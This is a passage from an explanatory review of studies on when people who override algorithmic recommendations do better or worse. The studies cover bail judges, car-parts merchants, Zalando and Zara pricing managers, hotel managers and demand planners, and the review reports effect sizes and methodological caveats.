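Some judges handled few cases, so luck could make them look better or worse than they were. In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and correcting for luck raises the share to 90%. This is because the average judge did worse than the algorithm, so a judge who seems to have narrowly beaten it on a small number of cases probably didn't. The correction assumes that judges' true performance follows a normal distribution, but a method without that assumption gives a similar share,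 92%.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. The difference is about 15% of the average misconduct rate and has a standard error of half a percentage point. An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The override counts help explain the loss. Judges jailed 3,784 people whom the algorithm would have released and released 3,142 whom it would have jailed, so they released nearly as many people overall as it recommended. Of those they released against its advice, 29% committed misconduct. These overrides could have reduced misconduct only if the people jailed against its advice were riskier still. Combining the study's estimates suggests that they were no riskier than the average defendant recommended for release, at about 14%, although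 the uncertainty is wide.

Angelova and colleagues also compare the judges with a court that releases people at random. Such a court would see 14.7% misconduct whatever share it released, because a random group has the same average risk as the whole. Among the people the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, but it would have raised the number of people who committed misconduct from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants, because more defendants would have been free.

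They estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random release. This result is fragile because the two rates are close together and the 14.7% is uncertain. The share rises to 92% if the fitted line is allowed to bend, falls to 41% without the adjustment for shifts, and is 14% for defendants charged with felonies. Across the same checks, the share doing worse than the algorithm stays between 74% and 98%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is good, and much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than random release.

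Individual judges' results also persisted over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each extra point of misconduct, relative to the algorithm, that a judge's earlier cases predicted, the later cases had 0.69 extra points on average. If the differences between judges had been pure luck, the earlier results would not have predicted the later ones.

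### Did frequent overriders do worse?

A judge's override rate had no statistically significant relationship with her performance. Angelova and colleagues say this rules out the possibility that the better judges simply followed the algorithm more often, but their estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion.

They test the relationship in two ways. In the first, they label 43 judges "low-skill" because each has at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and label the other 19 "high-skill". Many of the high-skill judges probably fell slightly short of the algorithm too, since only about six of the 62 judges are likely to have beaten it. For each extra percentage point of overriding, a judge was 1.4 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.7 points less likely to 1.8 points more likely.

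The second test uses each judge's estimated performance directly, so it discards less information. Each extra percentage point of overriding was associated with 0.20 points more misconduct relative to the algorithm (standard error 0.12), with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.44. By this estimate, a judge who overrides 25% of recommendations would have a misconduct rate two points worse than one who overrides 15%, a difference equal to most of the average judge's shortfall against the algorithm. The data are also compatible with the judge who overrides more doing slightly better, or more than four points worse.

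The average judge overrode 18% of recommendations and lost 2.4 points, so if every override did the same amount of harm, each percentage point of overriding would lose a judge about 0.13 points. The confidence interval easily includes that figure, and it also includes zero. We therefore can't tell from this study whether frequency is irrelevant or whether each additional override is as harmful as the average one. With only 62 judges, the true loss would have had to be about 0.34 points per percentage point for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

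More judges would help, but override rates would still be a crude measure here. A lenient judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking can override often while her difference stays at zero, which makes any link between override rates and skill harder to see. Combining overrides in opposite directions also obscures the link, because a judge who jails many low scorers and a judge who releases many high scorers can both have an override rate of 20%.

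Both estimates point towards frequent overriders doing worse, as the results for recruiters did. Hoffman and colleagues had 445 recruiters, which made a modest relationship easier to detect, so the bail study doesn't contradict theirs. But it does suggest that override rates are a poor way to identify good judges, because they account for about 6% of the variation in judges' estimated performance. Some of the remaining variation is luck, but the persistence of judges' results shows that some of it is skill.

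A judge's leniency didn't predict the misconduct rate among the people they released either. Release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, yet misconduct was no higher for lenient judges. If all judges were equally good at ranking defendants by risk, we would expect it to be higher, because a lenient judge has to release riskier defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

The high-skill and low-skill judges responded to the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. Both groups were more likely to release people facing drug charges, for example, and 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole. Their release rates were nearly identical at every risk score, so the better judges were no more likely than the others to reserve their overrides for borderline scores.

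Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts that the algorithm also used. This let them estimate what would have happened if judges had stuck to their own usual patterns. The misconduct rate would have been 0.7 points above the algorithm's for the low-skill judges and 0.2 points above it for the high-skill judges. In reality, the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the high-skill judges' rate was 1.5 points below it. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from decisions that the model could not predict, which is where private information would matter. Luck probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges into groups.

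The written reports give some clues about what that information was. Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although Angelova and colleagues found that the address did not predict misconduct especially well. High-skill judges gave more weight to violent charges involving an adult victim, which did predict misconduct. These differences are suggestive at best, because the researchers compared 21 characteristics and found three significant differences, when about one would be expected by chance. Adding the facts from the reports to the model also explained only a little more of the low-skill judges' losses.

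The groups also set different conditions of release. Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score, without being told what the defendant could afford. High-skill judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some high-skill judges may have got better results by helping the defendants they released, even if they were no better at predicting misconduct.

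Of seven background characteristics, only previous work as a police officer clearly predicted performance. Relative to the algorithm, former police officers had misconduct rates about 2.5 percentage points higher than other judges did. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they have no direct evidence for this. Experience, a law degree and previous work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference.

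The researchers also asked the judges what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 answered. High-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The answers fit the court records reasonably well, but the group was small, and judges may not know or admit what influences them.

### When the same judges overrode more or less

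Two pieces of evidence follow the same judges as their override rates changed, which removes lasting differences between one judge and another.

Judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal, even though a different judge had usually released that defendant and the case gave almost no information about the defendants who came next. Release rates fell by about 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

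Low-skill judges accounted for the drop in the release rate, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill judges' release rate at its lowest in the second shift after the case, about 12 percentage points below its earlier level. The difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

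These judges overrode the algorithm more often. Most of the extra people they jailed had release recommendations, and harsh overrides rose by 5.2 points. If the judges had become better at spotting danger, misconduct among the people they still released should have fallen, but it hardly changed. The standard error on that estimate is 2.5 points, so a moderate improvement is possible. Still, the shocking case gave the judges no reason to distrust the algorithm's recommendation for the next defendant.

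In the second case, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges who overrode less often around partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so fewer lenient overrides put more people in jail without a clear benefit, even though the algorithm outperforms the typical judge in this setting. The judges may have followed the algorithm to protect themselves rather than because they had worked out which of their overrides were mistaken.

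Albright's study of bail in Kentucky supports the idea that self-protection affects override rates. Recommendations there made judges more lenient in marginal cases, and Albright's 2025 version attributes this to reduced liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a similar incentive takes the form of a penalty for wrong overrides. A judge may override less after a court introduces recommendations, even if her opinion of the algorithm hasn't improved.

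### Objections to the study

The estimates for jailed defendants depend on extrapolating beyond what many judges actually did, so an error in the extrapolation would make the benchmark wrong. To test this, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then assumed the best and the worst about the few remaining defendants. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The check works well because at least one judge released everybody at the lower scores, which left little to guess.

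The method also requires judges to have received similar defendants. Across all cases, a judge's leniency was not significantly related to the defendants' recorded characteristics, as expected under random assignment. Among defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, those characteristics differed more between judges, but chance could still explain the differences.

Different priorities don't seem to explain the judges' poor results. When the researchers counted only violent arrests, and so ignored missed court dates, 94% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did worse. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants of equal risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so accepting extra misconduct for the sake of racial fairness doesn't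 seem to explain the poor results of the rest.

Some aims are harder to test for. A judge might release a riskier defendant because the defendant has children at home or would lose a job. The law in this city lets judges consider such circumstances only if they bear on misconduct, but judges may do it anyway. The researchers found similar results across groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, which makes a hidden aim less likely but doesn't rule one out. The problem is worse at sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once, so an override that leads to more crime could still serve the law's purposes.

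People also disagree on the more basic question of what makes a decision good. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that whom to jail is a philosophical and political question, and that it is hard to write an algorithm where people haven't reached a consensus. Comparing judges at their own release rates avoids part of this dispute because it doesn't require deciding how many people to jail. The comparison still depends on the assumption that, for a given number of releases, less misconduct is better.

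Finally, the study covered only one city and tested the algorithm on that city's defendants. The judges decided mostly from paperwork and hardly spoke to defendants. Judges who question defendants or hear from their lawyers at length might have more useful information that the algorithm lacks, and their overrides might do better. But a stronger algorithm would be harder for them to beat. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

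### Evidence from other bail studies

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who never saw its advice. Their abstract, as reposted by The Living Library, reports a simulation in which the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. They also found that judges tended to treat noise as useful information, much as the low-skill judges did after a shocking case. Because the judges never saw the algorithm's advice, the results show how much it might improve on their decisions, but not whether judges who override such advice most often do worst.

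Shin's *Replication Codes for Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* provides the code for an experiment that Imai and colleagues ran in a real court. They gave a judge a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the others. Because the cases were chosen at random, comparing the two groups shows the effect of seeing the score. To find out whether the judge's overrides helped, researchers also need to know what the algorithm alone would have achieved, but they can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The experiment also had only one judge, so it can't compare frequent overriders with rare ones.

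## Retail merchants whose overrides were put to a randomised test

A retailer can block a random share of its merchants' overrides and see what the algorithm's choices earn instead, whereas a bail court can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A car-parts retailer and the online fashion company Zalando have run such experiments. They mainly test whether the average override makes money, but they also give some evidence on whether merchants override in the right cases.

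Randomly blocking overrides doesn't by itself show whether merchants who override more often do worse. Suppose one merchant makes 50 overrides worth €10 each and another makes 500 worth €4 each. Pooling them would give an average of about €4.50 per override, which wouldn't show that the frequent overrider's changes are worth less apiece or that she adds four times as much profit.

### Car parts flagged for removal

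*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could accept the removal or override it. Every override therefore kept in stock a product that the tool had flagged for removal.

The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer randomly chose about 15% of the stores and followed the tool there, whatever the merchant preferred. In the rest, the merchant's decision stood. The experiment compared stores carrying the same product, so merchants couldn't look bad merely because they were responsible for slow sellers. The main analysis left out products that the tool had flagged in fewer than 30 stores, so it provides little evidence about parts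 with a narrow market.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides increased profits on products with growing sales but reduced them on mature and declining products.

The contrast between growing products and mature or declining ones is more robust than the average loss. It held when the researchers changed the assumed cost of holding stock from 25% of the product's cost to 20% or 30%, whereas the average loss was significant only at the 10% level when they assumed 30%. In these checks, merchants' discretion gained roughly three times as much on a growing product as it lost on a mature or declining one. The average was still negative because growing products were uncommon, making up about a tenth of the cases when the estimates are combined. If they had made up more than about a quarter, with the same merchants and the same effects at each stage, the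 average would have been positive.

### Why a short sales history favours the merchant

A tool that relies on past sales has little data about a new product. A merchant may know, for example, that a car model sold well three years ago and that its owners will soon need new brake pads. Kesavan and Kushwaha's results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

The value of that knowledge falls as sales accumulate. Suppose a part's monthly sales at a store vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 2, and the merchant's own estimate of the average typically misses by 1. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best forecast after *n* months gives the merchant's estimate a weight of

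(4/*n*) / (4/*n* + 1).

That is 80% after one month, 50% after four and 10% after three years. The merchant knows as much as before, but the tool has improved. A simple tool that averages past sales will also predict too low when demand is rising.

However, merchants may not have needed knowledge of individual products. Someone who kept every flagged product out of habit would also do well on growing products and badly on declining ones. If so, the retailer could get the same benefit by setting the tool not to remove growing products. To conclude that merchants used knowledge of individual products, we would need to know whether they kept the right growing products and let the others go.

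### How people change prices at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando. The company's algorithm forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then chooses the discount expected to earn the most profit, subject to a revenue target and other limits. That discount takes effect unless someone changes it.

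Category managers propose the changes. Each knows a narrow part of the fashion market closely, such as men's outdoor sportswear. Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets and don't judge individual prices, so the overrides reflect the category managers' judgement.

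Category managers can only lower the algorithm's price, so they can help when a product is too expensive to sell, but not when the algorithm has discounted it too heavily. They also set the same discount in every country, although the algorithm prices each country separately. A single override can therefore be right in four countries and wrong in eight. Huelden and colleagues attribute the uniform discount partly to scale, since the average category contains about 39,000 products.

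Products with overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit, so they earned roughly half as much profit per euro of revenue as the company as a whole. This doesn't show that overrides reduce profit. Managers often intervene because a product isn't selling, and such a product might have earned even less at the algorithm's price.

### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

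Zalando began with overrides that it expected to be able to block with little loss. For each override, it compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and used only the half for which the manager's price compared least favourably. The experiment lasted 15 days and included 32,897 products in 12 countries, or about 125,000 combinations of product and country.

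Huelden and colleagues randomised clusters of similar products rather than individual products. If one pair of boots had returned to a higher price while a similar pair stayed cheap, shoppers might have switched to the cheap pair, which would have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their proposals to it.

Blocking managers from making these overrides raised clothing prices by roughly a third. Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

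Blocking more than tripled profit, but from a small base. If the products are split into two halves by predicted quality, one half would have made a loss without blocking, partly cancelling the other half's profit.

Within this group, the gain from blocking overrides was 58% smaller in money terms for the better-ranked half than for the worse-ranked half. Revenue fell by about the same share in both halves.

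Blocking overrides also made each product's price vary more between countries. This suggests that using the same discount across countries contributed to the losses, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the discount's size, because blocking an override removed both at once.

### Blocking every override

The next experiment came closer to testing ordinary practice. Zalando blocked all overrides for a random part of its range, whatever their predicted margin. The experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. Managers had approved overrides on about 7% of the product-country combinations.

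On products with overrides, blocking the overrides raised prices by about 15% and reduced revenue by 38%. Profit fell by an estimated 13%, but the data are also compatible with a small rise. Huelden and colleagues split these products into two groups at the median predicted margin difference. The table gives the effect of blocking in both experiments, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

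| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit | Confidence interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half only | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all overrides | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking the higher-ranked overrides clearly reduced profit. Profit on those products was about 47% higher with the managers' prices than with the algorithm's. Many of the managers' overrides were therefore valuable, even though the managers could only cut prices and had to apply the same discount everywhere.

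Across Zalando's whole range, most of which had no overrides, the effects were much smaller. Sales fell by 5.5%, and the estimated falls in revenue (3.7%) and profit (3.6%) were not statistically significant. The revenue estimate is about what we would expect, because a 38% fall in revenue from products that supply 15% of the total would reduce the total by nearly 6%.

The algorithm may also have compensated for the blocked overrides. Average prices across the whole range fell by 0.3%, and Huelden and colleagues suspect that the algorithm lowered other prices to keep the overall level balanced. The results for overridden products alone would miss any effect of those price cuts.

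Before the experiment, products in the blocked group were already earning about 22% less than those in the control group, a gap that chance could explain. The estimates in the table adjust for this gap, which makes them more trustworthy than a simpler comparison that uses only the period after blocking began. The simpler comparison makes overrides look better, because it shows blocking them cut profit on the affected products by 30%, a barely statistically significant result.

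### How far the two experiments agree

In both experiments, blocking lower-ranked overrides was better for profit than blocking higher-ranked ones. The gain from blocking the lower-ranked half was very large in the first experiment but uncertain in the second.

Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant gain in the second experiment to a smaller sample. That explains the imprecise estimate, but not why even the top of its range, 30%, is so far below 237%. The gap may be partly because the overrides were less drastic. Blocking the lower-ranked half raised prices by about 15%, less than half as much as in the first experiment. The percentages also have different bases, and the experiments covered different countries and weeks. The second experiment therefore supports the ranking but only weakly supports the claim that the lower-ranked overrides lose money.

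Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. A manager who discounts an overstocked boot may lose profit today but avoid a deeper cut at the end of the season. A manager may also sell out of a boot that would have fetched more next month. The experiments recorded daily profits only while the blocking lasted, so they can't show which happens more often.

### How a forecast can recognise a good override

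The company's own forecasts could be used to identify human prices that beat the algorithm's. This may seem odd, because if a lower price was better according to the forecasts, the algorithm should already have chosen it.

Huelden and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in Zalando's limits on the algorithm, which restrict how far a price can move from one week to the next and how large a discount can be. These limits protect the company when a forecast is badly wrong. A manager can exceed them, and when the forecast also predicts a good margin at the manager's price, the company has two reasons to think the larger cut is safe.

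On this account, some overrides succeed because the manager can do what the algorithm isn't allowed to do. Zalando might therefore gain from loosening the algorithm's limits as well as from keeping the managers. But looser limits would let through the forecasting errors that the company set the limits to prevent. The manager's agreement provides a check on those errors.

In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, Gouttes (2024), who worked on Zalando's pricing, notes that the company never discounts its best-sellers heavily. The model that predicts margins has therefore learned about deep discounts mainly from products that sold badly, so its estimate of how a popular product would respond is a guess. A manager who proposes an unusual price may get a poor predicted margin because the company has never tried anything like it.

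The model lacks some information entirely, and Gouttes gives the examples of a competitor's aggressive campaign and the European football championship. If a manager cuts prices for a reason like these, the predicted margin can't reflect it. Selective blocking could then remove the overrides that a company keeps human managers to make.

### Fewer price changes, more control over the goal

Zalando has since given people a different role in its sales campaigns. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a tool that replaced a mixture of algorithms, manual analysis and rules of thumb. For each product it chooses the discount that maximises

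long-term profit + α × revenue,

where revenue excludes returns and value-added tax. People choose α, which sets how much future profit the company will give up for sales now. If α is 0.1, the tool will accept ten cents less long-term profit for an extra euro of revenue. Staff can compare the predicted results for several values of α and can still intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances.

This lets managers change the tool's goal separately from disputing its price for one product. A manager who needs more revenue this week can raise α instead of cutting thousands of prices themselves, and the tool will look for products whose prices can be lowered with the least loss of profit. Gouttes says some human involvement will always be necessary because the managers, not the tool, are responsible for reaching financial targets.

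In 23 randomised tests across 12 markets in 2023 and 2024, the new tool earned about 6% more profit than the earlier mixture, with similar sales and revenue. The tests don't isolate the effect of removing overrides, because the new tool also had daily forecasts, a different objective and much faster calculations, any of which could have produced the gain.

### Zara's markdown managers

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, recorded how often its managers followed price recommendations but didn't randomly block their overrides. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies the chain's clearance sales, in which one manager per country set the markdowns each week. Software recommended prices to maximise revenue, and unlike Zalando's category managers, Zara's could go above the recommendation as well as below it.

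In the winter 2010 sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of recommendations, compared with 46.4% for managers of franchise countries. Both groups priced below the recommendation more often than above it. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median choice was a cut of about 20%.

The managers seem to have kept their habit of trying to sell everything. Before the software was introduced, they cut prices when they expected stock to last beyond the end of the sales. Afterwards, each extra week that a product would take to sell out still raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point. Leaving some stock unsold can earn more revenue in a clearance, but unsold stock is easier to notice than lost revenue.

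A heavier workload had opposite effects in the two groups. When own-store managers had one more price to set within a product group, they were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to do so, perhaps because they left the harder problems to the software.

IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, an article from Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's business school, reports that revenue was lower for the managers who deviated from the recommendations more often. This is the only direct comparison of frequent and rare overriders from these retailers, and it is weak evidence. Revenue was measured as clearance revenue divided by the full-price value of the initial stock, so a country with unpopular stock would score badly whatever its manager did. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that slow sales also prompted managers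 to override more, so overrides and low revenue could occur together even if the overrides did no harm.

The evidence that the recommendations were useful is stronger. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But the pilot measured the effect of introducing the software, not the value of each later override.

Zara later changed the display to draw attention to revenue. Showing managers their revenue score had no clear effect, but after Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers'. Zara changed every country's display at the same time, so this comparison is less reliable than an experiment. Adherence rose by 15 points among the least adherent quarter of franchise managers and fell by 5 points among the most adherent quarter.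 Some of that convergence could be managers returning to their usual adherence after an unusual season.

### When changing a price takes effort

At Zalando, the algorithm's price takes effect if a manager does nothing. At the nine hotels that Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) study in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, the old price stays unless a manager changes it. A hotel manager can accept a set of recommendations with one click but has to go through several screens to enter a different price.

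Managers changed the price of a given room for a given date about once a month, while the recommendations changed four times as often. When managers acted, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, or 95% of the time when the recommended change was more than a tenth of the current price. Counting every unchanged price as an override would make these managers seem resistant to advice that they usually accepted once they paid attention to it.

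Garcia and colleagues estimate a model in which managers have useful private information but rarely take the time to apply it. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced expected losses from wrong prices by only 1–2%. Handing all pricing to the algorithm would have reduced them by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions because no hotel in the study handed over its pricing.

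In the model, managers also have a reason to distrust the size of a recommendation. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software company exaggerates its recommended changes by about 20% because it wants busy managers to act. When managers entered their own price, they moved it on average by 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Some of their apparent resistance may therefore be a sensible correction for this exaggeration.

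### Selective blocking or a uniform limit

A company that wants fewer bad overrides could limit how many each manager makes, as in Frankel's cap on exceptions in hiring, and let the manager decide which ones to give up. With selective blocking, the company instead decides which overrides to stop, using a score such as the predicted margin. The better choice depends on whether the managers' judgment or the score is more accurate at identifying the weakest overrides.

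In Zalando's second experiment, blocking all overrides reduced profit by about 13% on the products that had them. As a rough comparison, the estimates imply that blocking only the lower-ranked half would have raised profit by about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that blocking half at random would have reduced it by about 6%. A limit that halved the number of overrides would do better than random blocking if managers kept their best ones, but how much better depends on how well they can identify them, which the experiment didn't measure.

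A uniform limit on overrides also treats all products alike. The car-parts retailer would have wanted its merchants to override more on growing products and less on mature and declining ones, but a uniform limit leaves that choice to the merchants, who on average kept too many older products. A rule based on a product's life-cycle stage would be simple to explain, though the retailer would need to test it on new decisions before relying on it.

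Managers may change their behaviour once selective blocking becomes permanent. They could learn which prices pass and stop proposing the rest, including good ones that score badly. They could also propose more overrides and check them less carefully, assuming the software will block the bad ones. The category managers in Zalando's first experiment didn't know about the blocking, so the experiment can't show how large these effects would be.

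The score could also become less accurate without anyone noticing, because once the company blocks every low-scoring override, it can't see how they would have performed. It can avoid this by letting a small random share through and comparing their profits with profits in the cases where it blocked the override.

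## Demand planners who adjust statistical forecasts

Zalando had to block its managers' overrides to learn what its algorithm's prices would have earned. A company that forecasts demand can compare the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted forecast with actual sales without blocking any adjustments, because its records normally contain all three. The comparison is imperfect, because a planner who cuts a forecast too far may leave shelves empty, and sales will then be lower than demand.

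Researchers have used these records mainly to study whether overrides help on average and whether planners override in the right cases. They compare products, companies and types of adjustment, but don't appear to link each planner's adjustment rate to their accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether planners who adjust more often forecast worse.

### Forecast value added

The benefit of an adjustment is its *forecast value added*:

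forecast value added = error of the system forecast − error of the adjusted forecast.

The value of an adjustment is the system's error minus the planner's, where the error is the distance between the forecast and actual sales. A positive value means that the planner helped. In an invented example, the system forecasts sales of 100 bottles of shampoo, and the planner raises the forecast to 130 because of a promotion. If the shop sells 120, the system's error is 20 and the planner's is 10, so the value of the adjustment is 10. If the shop sells only 95, the errors are 5 and 35, so the value is −30.

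Let *e* be the size of the correction that the system forecast needed and *c* the size of the planner's change. The value added is

- *c*, if the change is in the right direction and no larger than *e*;
- 2*e* − *c*, if it is in the right direction but larger than *e*;
- −*c*, if it is in the wrong direction.

Adjusting a forecast in the right direction makes it more accurate as long as the adjustment is less than twice the size needed. An adjustment can't raise or lower the forecast's error by more than its own size, so a single small one can't do much good or harm.

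### Adjustments at four companies

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) studied a retailer and three manufacturers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products. The researchers collected 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products, along with the final forecasts and actual sales. The version published in 2009, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, reports that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. The detailed figures here come from the 2006 version.

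Software extrapolated past sales one month ahead for the manufacturers and one week ahead for the retailer. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the forecasts and agree on changes. The food company adjusted 92% of its forecasts, the pharmaceutical company 63% and the household products company 61%. The retailer adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in the other. The overall share was only 19% because the retailer supplied most of the forecasts.

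The table gives the error before and after adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

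Lowering a forecast improved accuracy at both kinds of company, on both measures. Across raised and lowered forecasts combined, adjustment reduced the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points but increased the retailer's by about 13 points.

The planners' judgement was probably better than the retailer's results make it look. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) explain that these planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover all but the most extreme demand. Like the packers at Alibaba who chose larger boxes, the planners had a different goal when they made these overrides. But the retailer had never worked out what risk of running short it should accept, and it still called the figures forecasts, so other managers could mistake them for expected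 sales.

Planners may unintentionally confuse predicting demand with keeping products in stock. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when they saw a high target for keeping products in stock. In an earlier experiment by Fahimnia and other colleagues, such targets influenced forecasts even when people were clearly told to predict the most likely demand and rewarded for accuracy.

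Forecast value added also depends on how good the software is. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's was more accurate than the system. For the forecasts that planners lowered, this simple rule had a mean error of 24.5%, compared with 40.9% for the system and 28.5% after adjustment. The planners' cuts therefore reduced the error by 12 points, but the adjusted forecasts were still less accurate than the simple rule. Fildes and colleagues found that none of the companies had tuned its forecasting methods properly, so better software might have provided some of the value that planners added, at lower cost.

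Some evidence suggests that planners chose the right forecasts to change. At the manufacturers, the system's median error was 13.6% on forecasts that planners left alone and about 20% on those they adjusted, and the retailer's figures were similar. But the manufacturers' planners also left some very large errors untouched. The mean error on their unadjusted forecasts was 60.5%, and forecasting no change in sales would have cut it to 37.5%.

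### Why counting adjustments misleads

Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments into small and large at the median size and checked how often planners moved the system forecast toward actual sales. At the manufacturers, small increases were in the right direction 55% of the time and large ones 74%. Small cuts were in the right direction 63% of the time and large ones 79%. At the retailer, small increases were in the right direction only 36% of the time.

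Suppose two planners each handle 100 products, and when they change a forecast in the right direction, they never overshoot actual demand. Carla raises 50 forecasts by 4 units each and is right 18 times, which is the retailer's rate for small increases. She removes 72 units of error but adds 128, so total error rises by 56 units. Dev makes only five changes, all cuts of 40 units, and is right four times, which is close to the manufacturers' rate for large cuts. His changes reduce total error by 120 units.

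Carla's problem is her poor success rate, not the number of changes she makes. If she were right 32 times out of 50, roughly the manufacturers' rate for small cuts, the same number of equally small changes would improve the forecasts by 56 units. The companies' results also don't support judging planners by how often they adjust. The food company adjusted nearly every forecast and gained accuracy on average, while the retailer adjusted least often and lost the most accuracy. The retailer's planners had a different goal, though, so that comparison is weaker evidence.

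Telling planners to make bigger changes to forecasts wouldn't necessarily help. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes do better because planners need good information before they risk an embarrassing mistake. Small changes are more often tweaks, or hedges when the information is unreliable. A planner who doubled every small change to meet a minimum size would have no better information than before.

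### How the error measure can reverse a finding

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the mean error rose by more than ten points but the median error fell by nearly three. Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the damage to a few extremely bad adjustments. Whether a company concludes that planners should stop raising forecasts could therefore depend on whether it looks at the mean or the median.

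Percentage errors exaggerate how badly a planner did when the forecast was too high, because they divide the size of the miss by actual sales. If a planner forecasts 100 units for a promotion and the shop sells 20, the error is 400%. A forecast that is too low can never have an error above 100%. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, warn that outliers and low sales distort percentage errors in this kind of data.

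The distortion also favours planners who cut forecasts. Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. A forecast of 100 misses by 50 units either way, which is an error of 100% if sales are 50 and 33% if they are 150, for an average of 67%. If a planner lowers the forecast to 50, it will either be exactly right or miss by 100 units. The average percentage error halves to 33%, although the average miss is still 50 units.

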